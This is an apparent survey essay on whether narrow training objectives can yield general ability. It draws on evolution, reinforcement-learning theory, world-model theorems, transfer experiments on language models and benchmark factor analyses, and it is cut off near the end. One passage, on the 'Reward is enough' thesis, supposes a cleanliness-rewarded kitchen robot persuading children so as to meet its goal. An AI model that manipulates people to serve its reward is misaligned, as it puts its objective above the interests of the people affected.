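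Goldfeder and colleagues also report an objection from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who both say that this reasoning confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

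Humans can't solve most possible problems, but neither can any other brain or computer. For example, a rule might assign a yes or no to each of the roughly 10^30 settings of 100 switches. Most such rules have no description much shorter than the full list of answers, which no physical device could store. Humans, mice and supercomputers all fail at almost every problem of this kind, so we can't use this failure to judge which of them is more general.

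Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human intelligence is not universal, and argue that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play only chess. Algorithms descended from AlphaGo, a program that mastered the board game Go, could also learn chess and Atari video games. They were more general than Deep Blue but couldn't fetch milk from a shop.

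The evolutionary argument depends only on the claim that people can learn many things for which selection never directly prepared them. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that people can quickly learn a wide range of impressive skills, but say these skills fall within the range of tasks that humans evolved to address. That range includes rocket design only if it covers almost any problem that people can solve by reasoning about causes and quantities, and a range that broad is enough for the argument.

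Their case for specialised AI is stronger. With limited resources, a system that concentrates on one task can usually do it better than one that spreads its capacity over unrelated tasks. Developers might therefore prefer specialised systems even if narrow training could produce a general one.

### One objective in a rich environment

Much of this dispute comes from two meanings of "narrow". Christiano calls fitness a narrow metric, meaning that evolution has a narrow objective, while Karpathy says that animals face many tasks, meaning that their environment is broad. Both can be right. Human evolution is good evidence that a narrow objective can produce general ability, but it is almost no evidence about whether a narrow environment can, because our ancestors didn't live in one.

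AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing each game against itself. Language models instead start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict a very large and varied body of text.

| Learner | Objective | Environment | Abilities that resulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapeworms | Leave descendants | Other animals' bodies | Few |
| Human ancestors | Leave descendants | Many habitats, foods and rivals | Many |
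| AlphaZero playing Go | Win | One board game | Many, all within Go |
| Language model in pretraining | Predict the next word | Text on almost every subject | Many |

In these cases, breadth of ability is more closely related to the environment than to the objective. But a varied environment is not enough by itself, since other animals have also evolved in varied environments without developing comparably broad abilities.

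Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) develop the idea into a theory of intelligence in *Reward is enough*. They work on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful action instead of having it copy examples. They hypothesize that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving a single aim, to get as much reward as possible from the environment.

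Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel that acts only to reduce its hunger. It must recognise and handle good nuts, choose and remember hiding places, and perhaps mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness might need to understand conversation, predict the next mess, and persuade children to make less mess. Many other rewards would require similar abilities, so Silver and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward may not matter much for reaching general intelligence.

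They also explain why a rich environment favours learning over fixed skills. A person might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, farm or hunt, and face locusts or war. A brain could not hold the detailed knowledge needed for every possible life, so it has to learn what its own life requires.

"Reward Is Enough" uses AlphaZero as its main evidence. Earlier Go researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had trouble combining the solutions. AlphaZero learned all these parts of the game together, although its only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game. With the same method in chess, it learned different skills, such as keeping its pieces mobile. This is convincing evidence that one reward can produce many abilities, but all of these abilities were for the game AlphaZero was trained to play.

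The hypothesis is a conjecture for richer environments. An environment can reward an ability that the learner never acquires. A squirrel that could tell others where food was in exchange for help might do very well, but no squirrel has evolved to do so. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee how much experience a system would need, and that learning would fail in some environments.

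In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to having only one reward. They agree that evolution has a single objective, reproductive fitness, but the animals it produced have many, including food, water, company and avoiding pain. These objectives work on different timescales, since pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days.

They also point out that adding up several objectives with fixed weights can rule out good compromises. Suppose a forager can go far from camp and get 10 units of food and no safety, stay at camp and get 10 units of safety and no food, or forage nearby and get 4 units of each. If the two weights add up to 1, foraging nearby always scores 4 and one of the other options always scores at least 5, so no weights would make the forager choose the compromise.

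A single reward can still handle this example if the designer multiplies food by safety instead of adding them. The compromise would then score 16 and the extremes zero. Fitness works somewhat like this, since its components multiply. Vamplew and colleagues' point about new tasks is a stronger objection to using a single reward. A robot that has learned only what affects cleanliness may know little that helps when its owner asks for dinner. If it had tracked food, heat and noise separately, it could use that knowledge immediately. A narrow objective may therefore leave gaps in what a system learns, even in a rich environment, unless pursuing it also requires learning about other things.

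### What a general agent must know

Yudkowsky and Soares compare two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to places she has never visited. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned something like Beth's map.

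Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the next state is *s′* with a fixed probability P.
- The agent has at least two possible actions, can see which state it is in, and can eventually get from any state to any other.
- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth, *n*, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
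- The agent's choices are not random. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ measures how far it may fall short.

A world model here means an estimate of P for every combination of state, action and next state. The theorem says that anyone who can give the agent goals and observe its choices can calculate such a model, with an error in each P of at most

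√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.075. At a depth of 10,001 it is at most 0.0075. Even if the agent does half as well as possible at depth 101, the error is at most 0.1. Agents that can carry out long plans must therefore contain accurate information about their environment, even if they often fail.

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. For example, a door might open 70% of the time when the agent pushes it. The agent must push the door ten times, returning to it each time. It can aim for the door to open at most *r* times or more than *r* times, and its first action reveals which it chose.

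The better bet is "more than 6" when *r* is 6, with a 65% chance, and "at most 7" when *r* is 7, with a 62% chance. An ideal agent therefore changes its bet when *r* goes from 6 to 7, which shows that the door's chance of opening is between about 65% and 74%. More pushes narrow the range. An agent with a δ of 0.5 might switch one step early or late, so its choices give a less precise estimate. An observer can reconstruct the whole environment by repeating the test for every action in every state.

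Richens and colleagues show that *n* suitably chosen goals are enough for the proof, so the agent doesn't need to succeed at every possible goal. Each of these goals covers many alternatives, however. With ten pushes, for example, "at most 7" covers 968 different sequences of results. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves a similar result using goals with only two alternatives each. It also extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below 0.5, and to environments that the agent can't fully see.

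Richens and colleagues trained agents in a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model, and its average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result does not extend to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even an ideal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the size of the probabilities. If one button works 99% of the time and another 1%, the agent presses the first, but it would do the same if the figures were 51% and 49%, because it only has to identify the better button.

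An agent with few goals may know little. Someone who only walks from home to work can do so perfectly without knowing the rest of the town. The theorem shows that broad competence requires a world model, but not that narrow training will produce one. Narrow training could produce one if its few tasks happened to require knowledge of the whole environment. Richens and colleagues think such sets of simple tasks exist. Their *n* goals are an example, but they designed those goals to test every part of the environment.

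An agent can also have the information without being able to use it well. The rules of chess are a perfect model of the game, yet most people who know them play badly. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show whether an agent uses its model to plan. A model can also be inaccurate about rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, an agent with a δ of 0.1 at depth 101 could imply a probability nearly six times the true value without violating the bound.

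Moving to a different environment takes more knowledge than pursuing a new goal in a familiar one. Someone who knows that two things always change together can often plan well without knowing which causes the other, but they need to know the cause if new circumstances break the link. In earlier work, Richens and Tom Everitt showed that agents which adapt to enough such changes must have learned about causes. Human engineering often creates unfamiliar conditions, so building a spacecraft takes more ability than the 2025 theorem guarantees.

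Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could make some theories of human intelligence unnecessary, including those based on social complexity or uncertain food supplies. If an animal must achieve long sequences of goals without repeated attempts, because failure may kill it, it needs a world model whether or not it lives in a group. But the result doesn't explain why our ancestors came to pursue such goals, since some animals, such as tapeworms, leave descendants without long plans. Theories about hunting, rivals and child-rearing try to answer that question by explaining why longer plans and more varied goals benefited humans.

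## What AI systems learn from narrow training

Researchers can test the evolutionary argument more directly with AI systems than with fossils or studies of foragers, because they can choose what a system is trained on and then test it on something else. A good result on the new task counts as transfer only if the training caused it. How much it supports the argument depends on whether the training objective, the environment, or both were narrow.

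### Agents that learned one game

The early evidence comes from games and is now mainly of historical interest. AlphaZero learned Go with a narrow objective in a narrow environment, and it gained no ability outside the game. It learned chess by starting again with an untrained network.

Skill at one video game can be even narrower. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced a game called CoinRun. The player starts at the far left of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train agents on a fixed set and test them on new ones. Agents trained on few levels did well on those levels but much worse on new ones, and the gap became small only when they trained on a large number of levels.

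All the agents trained on the same narrow objective, so some handled new CoinRun levels better because they had trained on a wider variety of levels. But even an agent that could finish any level could only play CoinRun.

### When memorising gives way to a general method

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how much variety a network needs before it learns a general method. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to work out hidden rules from examples. Each rule is a list of eight numbers, *w*. An input is another list of eight numbers, *x*, and the output is

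y = w·x + noise

where w·x means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results. The network receives 16 inputs in turn and must predict each output from the examples before it. This objective stayed the same while the researchers varied how many different rules the network met in training.

A network could solve these problems in two ways. Suppose, for simplicity, that each rule has only one number, and that training included only the rules y = 0.5x and y = x. The network is then given two examples of a new rule, y = 2x. In these examples, 1 gives 2 and 2 gives 4, and the network must predict what 3 gives.

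- A memoriser considers only the rules from training. It weights each one by e^(−E/2σ²), where E is the rule's total squared error on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the experiment. E is 5 for y = x and 11.25 for y = 0.5x, so the memoriser gives y = x about 270,000 times as much weight and predicts 3.
- A general method calculates the rule from the examples. The best formula here, called ridge regression, divides the sum of x times y by the sum of x² plus σ². That gives 10/5.25, or 1.9, so the prediction is 5.7, close to the correct answer of 6.

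The memoriser is more accurate on rules from training because it chooses among fewer possibilities. Training that only minimises error should therefore produce memorisers.

Networks trained on up to about 64 rules behaved like a memoriser, while those trained on more rules did better on new ones than a memoriser could. Raventós and colleagues then tested the effect of more practice on the same rules. In the main experiment, each network saw 128 million sequences of examples, or about 7,800 per rule with 16,384 rules and 3,900 per rule with 32,768. The researchers increased the number of sequences per rule up to fourfold. The extra practice made the network trained on 16,384 rules more like a memoriser and worse on new rules, but it made the network trained on 32,768 rules more like the general method, even though a memoriser would have scored better in training. For a smaller network, the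 effect of extra practice reversed between 2,048 and 4,096 rules.

The number of rules needed also grew slowly. It roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the length of a rule, from 8 numbers to 16 to 32, even though the range of possible rules grows exponentially with length.

This is good evidence that a narrow objective can produce a general method if the environment is varied enough. If natural selection works similarly, more generations might make a species more specialised in a uniform environment and more general in a varied one. But every task in the experiment was of the same mathematical type, and the networks learned to find any rule of that type but no others, so we can't infer from the threshold how much variety would produce ability across different subjects.

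### Training a language model only on mathematics

Language models go through broad pretraining before researchers give them narrow training. In the usual method of reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes the steps in the correct solutions more likely. The objective and the environment are narrow at this stage, but the model's whole training environment is broad because it includes pretraining.

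In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base model on mathematics problems alone. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, and another by imitating a larger model's correct solutions to the same problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
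|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

Both copies got much better at mathematics, but the one that learned by imitation became worse at programming and at ordinary conversation. Huan and colleagues saw the same contrast among more than 20 models that other developers had released. They also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activity and choice of words less than imitation did. A likely reason is that it reinforces solutions the model wrote itself, while imitation pushes the model towards another model's way of writing.

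Some of the apparent transfer may come from better answer formatting rather than better reasoning. After training on competition mathematics, the model's planning score rose by 55 points, more than its score for competition mathematics. It would be odd if mathematics problems taught more planning than mathematics. The untrained model may have been able to plan but bad at presenting its answers in a form the scoring program would accept. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) investigates how much of the gain on unpractised subjects comes from answer format.

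### Which subjects gain from training on others

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled Guru, a collection of problems in six subjects: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and reading tables. They trained copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), each on 3,000 problems from one subject, and tested them on all six.

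The model improved at mathematics, programming and science whichever subject it practised, but it improved much at the other three only when it practised them directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had included plenty of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice at reasoning helped the model use what it had already learned. Within mathematics and programming, practising other subjects raised scores more on easy tests than on hard ones.

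An extreme example is a grid puzzle, in which the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics, scored 1%, while a model of the same size trained on all six Guru subjects scored 39%. Because the test gives partial credit, the 1% score may mean that Open-Reasoner-Zero often failed to fill in the grid in the required form.

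Training on harder problems can also reduce transfer. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems instead of a mix of easy and difficult ones, its score on a mathematics competition rose from 52.1% to 58.4%, but its score on a basic programming test fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Training on all six subjects together did about as well in each subject as training on that subject alone, or better.

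In *When Domains Interact* (2026), models reached about 30% on a puzzle test after practising puzzles, while practice in other subjects brought little or no improvement. A model that learned science and then practised mathematics scored 12.9 points lower on science than one that stopped after science. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with another model judging the answers, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Much of the improvement in mathematics from either kind of training therefore probably comes from mathematics the model had learned in pretraining. Training on mathematics helped less with open-ended writing and conversation.

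### Games and puzzles

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave language models even narrower practice. The models played three simple games against themselves: noughts and crosses, a negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. They were rewarded only for the result of each game. Liu and colleagues then tested them on eight sets of exam-style questions: six in mathematics, one in science and one covering many subjects.

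| Starting model | Average before | Average after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 61.8% |

Training on poker alone raised the first model's average to 43.4%, so most of the gain did not require training on all three games. Imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7%. Training against a fixed opponent, one of Google's Gemini models, raised the win rate from zero to 62.5% but improved the reasoning scores less than self-play did. A model that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so the game gets harder as it improves. Our ancestors may have faced similar pressure from clever rivals.

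Liu and colleagues used another AI model to look for habits of reasoning that might explain the transfer. Late in training, the models considered cases one at a time in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics solutions. This makes it plausible that some habits carried over, but they could also appear in both because training drew on something the models already did.

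The table supports the second explanation. The three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two already trained in instruction-following or reasoning gained 2 points or less. Results were similar on a dice game that none of the models had practised. The first model won 0.2% of these games before training and at least 97.6% after practising any one of the three training games. Alibaba's ordinary instruction-following version of the same model also won at least 97.6%, without any practice at games. Other kinds of training could therefore probably have provided much of what self-play did.

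*Stratagem* (2026) also criticises this type of self-play, because a reward for winning reinforces a trick that works in one game as much as reasoning that would work elsewhere. It adds a reward for abstract reasoning and reports larger gains in mathematics. The added reward makes the objective less narrow, since the researchers are partly selecting for transfer.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally et al., 2026) separates the effects of different stages of training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four kinds of logic puzzle and gave it 32 attempts at each of 100 very hard mathematics problems. Before the puzzle training, the model solved 16 problems at least once. It solved 23 after learning to imitate a stronger model's puzzle solutions, and 29 after ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles, so reinforcement learning itself added only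 six. Reinforcement learning also made the model 70% less likely to propose a tentative idea and 80% less likely to abandon a failing one. When the researchers added a reward for unusual correct solutions, the model solved 36 problems and kept more of these habits.

Maniparambil and colleagues chose a model that already knew mathematics, so that any improvement would come from better searching and checking. Their results are good evidence that habits learned on puzzles can help with mathematics, but much weaker evidence that puzzles alone could produce mathematical ability. A network trained only on puzzles, or only on poker, could not even read a mathematics problem.

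### Whether the ability was already there

The main objection to these findings is that reinforcement learning brings out ability that the model gained in pretraining and does not add any. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by letting models try each problem many times. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is

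1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving one problem and a 2% chance of solving another. Training raises the first chance to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 elementary problems that it rarely got right, and found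 at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They contrast the trained models with game-playing agents, such as those for Go, which discovered strategies of their own.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with random rewards. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the ability must have come from a source other than the rewards.

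*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to a side effect of the training algorithm, which limits how much the probability of a word can change in one update. With a typical limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4% before the limit applies. For a word at 85%, the limit would be 102%, so nothing stops it from rising. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, and this model often reasoned by writing computer code, which happened to help.

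Another explanation, from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is that the model had seen the test in pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that when given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On fresh problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unsettled, partly because the experiments used different models, prompts and limits.

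*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards, which at first seemed to help only Qwen models, also raised the score of OLMo-2, an open American model, from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. It reports a similar pattern in Llama. The training prompts contained random strings of text in place of problems, but the gain depended on keeping an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. It is hard to see what the model could have learned about mathematics from these prompts, so the result is strong evidence that large gains can come from ability that a model already has.

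Training with correct rewards may also change few of a model's word choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a base model write solutions but replaced each word, or part of a word, where the trained version would have chosen a different one. These replacements affected about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. A few different choices can still have a large effect on a solution.

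### Evidence that training can add ability

Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with many attempts and found that the results depended on the task and the size of the model. On competition mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, but the 32-billion-parameter one did not within the range they tested. Training increased the number of grid puzzles that models of both sizes could solve. Settings that made the trained model's answers more varied also improved its results over many attempts, so pass@k is an imperfect measure of what a model can do.

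Several other papers report that training produced new abilities. *ProRL* reports that much longer training produced strategies its base models did not find even with extensive sampling. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which a trained model could reliably solve, within 16 attempts, problems that its base model could almost never solve in 1,024. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. That comparison is less convincing, because base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed far more than 16 attempts to catch up.

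Reinforcement learning also seems to give agents that use tools some new ability. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the trained agent scored 33.5% on one group of tasks with a single attempt at each, slightly below the base agent's 36.3%. With 64 attempts, it was 4 points ahead, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had found. The training did not help with mathematics, so the new ability was narrow.

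Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so whether a base model can solve a problem depends on how many attempts we allow. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will complete all ten about once in 170,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success at each step to 95%, it will complete all ten about 60% of the time. For practical purposes, the trained model can do something new, even though the base model could already do each step.

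Such training still requires a model that sometimes succeeds, because a model that never succeeds never receives a reward. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five calculations only if it had first seen examples of two-part chains. Without those examples it did not improve, even though it could do each calculation separately. An earlier study found that reinforcement learning could teach such combinations without examples, so the requirement may depend on the task. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that a model can apply its reasoning to another kind of context only if it saw that kind at least occasionally in pretraining. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning strengthened individual mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero in most cases that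 required a different strategy.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what training came before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it directly to a partly pretrained model and improved the model's results on school mathematics, whether the model had one attempt at each problem or 32. When imitation training came first, reinforcement learning mainly made the model more consistent. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) uses a stricter test, counting an ability as new only if the base model finishes eight attempts at a problem and gets them all wrong. By that standard, training mostly helped models finish in time and answer reliably, and rarely let them solve new problems. A model might fail eight times at a problem it can sometimes solve, so this test could overstate the number of new abilities, yet few gains passed it.

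Reinforcement learning can therefore extend a language model's abilities, but in these experiments it usually did so by strengthening and combining skills the model already partly had. Most of the experiments used small open-weight models, and larger models might find more new strategies, as Cheng and colleagues' mathematics results suggest.

### Practice and the ability to learn

Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) contains a well-known statement of the sceptical view. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, imagines two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks AI models are like an extreme version of the first student,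 because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

The comparison does not show that long practice prevents transfer, because a student who does well after 100 hours probably had more ability to begin with and might have had an even better career after 10,000. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with difficult mathematics is better evidence because they started from the same model each time, and more demanding practice made the model worse at basic programming. But training on a mixture of subjects avoided most of these losses, so developers can reduce the problem by varying the practice.

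Sutskever also thinks people probably have a better general way of learning than AI models, not just better built-in knowledge. People quickly learn to see and move, perhaps because selection shaped those abilities over hundreds of millions of years. But they also learn mathematics and programming from far fewer examples than AI models need, and programming is too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for it.

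If so, the most important product of human evolution was an ability to learn unfamiliar subjects, which a model can lack even if it scores well on many tests. However, built-in knowledge could also help with recent subjects. If Pinker is right that people reuse their understanding of space and force to think about abstractions, a programming student starts with some very old knowledge. People also designed programming languages and textbooks to suit human learners, which would make programming easier for a person than for a network that learns differently.

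## How even the abilities of broadly trained AI systems are

Language models learn from text on almost every subject during pretraining. If varied demands produce general ability, these models should be good at most things. Researchers have found that models that do well on one test usually do well on others, and they often call this a general factor in AI. Yet AI can now prove famous theorems while failing at picture questions that most people find easy.

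### Test scores that rise together

To look for a general factor, researchers treat each model like a person taking a set of mental tests. The tests are benchmarks, or standard sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes an early example, in which David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 models in 2024. The average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.73, and the largest factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores.

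Later studies found much the same. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a share of almost 70%, with signs of two smaller factors. In people, a single factor usually accounts for 40–60%, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

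Krakauer's own figure for AI is higher still, at 90%, but it comes from much less data. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, and only 19 of them had results on all five of his main tests. He also used a principal component instead of a factor. A factor includes only the variation that tests share, as *One Capability or Many?* (2026) explains, but a principal component also includes variation specific to single tests, so it tends to give a higher percentage.

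One of Krakauer's results seems to count against a general factor, but it is based on only the nine models that had scores on all six tests in the comparison. HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write short programs, had a correlation of only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge in many subjects. Krakauer suggests that the two abilities are nearly independent. In a sample that small, however, a correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7. MMLU-Pro is also too recent for the early, weak models to have taken it, and leaving out weak models lowers correlations. HumanEval had a correlation of 0.90 with a test of school arithmetic, even after Krakauer adjusted for the models' release dates. Krakauer also reports 28 positive correlations among six benchmarks, but six benchmarks make only 15 pairs, and the 28 belong to a set of eight.

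Krakauer argues that specialised abilities compete beneath the general factor, so that improving at one kind of task makes a model worse at another. When he removed the largest component, which is in effect an overall score, from the five main tests, the remaining correlations were mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing an overall score from five tests would give an average of about −0.25 even if the abilities did not compete. The remaining scores show only how far each result lies above or below what the overall score predicts. Because the five tests count almost equally towards the overall score, a model that is above the prediction on one test must be below it on others.

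Krakauer also argues that the general factor weakened as developers specialised. The largest component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the next six months. But each group contained only seven models, and average scores rose from 59% to 80%. As scores approach the maximum, the differences between models shrink and chance errors matter more, so correlations can fall without any specialisation. In none of his analyses was a second factor larger than chance could produce.

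### Why correlated scores can hide uneven ability

A correlation between scores on two tasks shows whether the models that are better at one are also better at the other, but not whether any one model is equally good at both. The invented scores below illustrate this.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| Medium | 75% | 60% | 20% |
| Large | 90% | 80% | 30% |

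Every pair of tests in the table has a correlation of 1, so a single factor explains all the variation. Yet the large model answers 90% of the knowledge questions correctly and only 30% of the vision questions. Real models show a similar pattern. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for each of several AI systems. The systems differ in overall level but have mostly the same strengths and weaknesses. Language, social understanding, and knowledge of facts and meanings are among their strongest abilities, while planning actions and keeping track of out-of-sight objects are among their weakest.

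The general factor also doesn't show that one process inside a model serves every task. As with human test scores, many overlapping processes could produce the same correlations. The correlations among AI scores could also arise because models differ greatly in size, training data and release date. Similarly, if researchers tested children aged 4 to 14 together, vocabulary would correlate with running speed without any shared ability, because older children do better at both.

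Kearns tested how much model size explains why models that do well on one reasoning task tend to do well on others, using results for 4,395 models on 19 tasks. The models ranged from under one billion to more than 140 billion parameters. A single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it. When Kearns subtracted the effect of size from each score, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the correlation but leaves much of it unexplained.

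Kearns goes further and describes the dominant factor as a stand-in for size. When a statistical model includes size as an influence on abilities, two large factors replace the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. But almost the same split appeared when Kearns left size out and only rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the way they level off. The split is therefore weak evidence about size, and the fall in the average correlation is better evidence.

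Release date has a similar effect. In Krakauer's data, it accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each of the main tests. After he removed this trend, the largest component still accounted for 77% of the variation, down from 90%. Neither adjustment corrects for differences in training data. Two models of the same size and age may have learned from very different amounts of text, or text of different quality, and the better-trained one is likely to score higher on almost everything.

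It is also unclear whether the models in these studies represent a larger population, as a sample of people can. Kearns doubts that AI models form such a population. Developers may release only the models that did well in private tests, and each year's models differ greatly from the previous year's. Many models are also closely related. The public leaderboard from which Kearns took the scores listed 4,576 models but only 64 distinct designs.

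Federiakin (2025) points out in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that a psychologist designing a test of science literacy has to show that the scores reflect science literacy rather than mathematical ability or general intelligence. Benchmark developers seldom define an ability so carefully, and usually rely on asking a very large number of questions. Different benchmarks may therefore correlate because they all require a model to read an exam question and reason in words. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "general achievement" because they found little sign of a separate ability to reason about new problems.

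Haznitrama and colleagues accept that their ten benchmarks largely measure the same thing. They also gave ten models visual puzzles that involve completing a pattern of shapes. Scores on these puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the average of the standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a precise figure, but a general factor might look weaker if more benchmarks required vision.

Training experiments are better evidence about what a model's abilities have in common, because researchers can change one ability and see which others improve. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that a language model has some abilities that it uses across many tasks and others that depend on particular training.

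### What the best models do well and badly

At their best, current AI systems perform at a very high level. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that include AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation in Lean of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and Lean is a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems.

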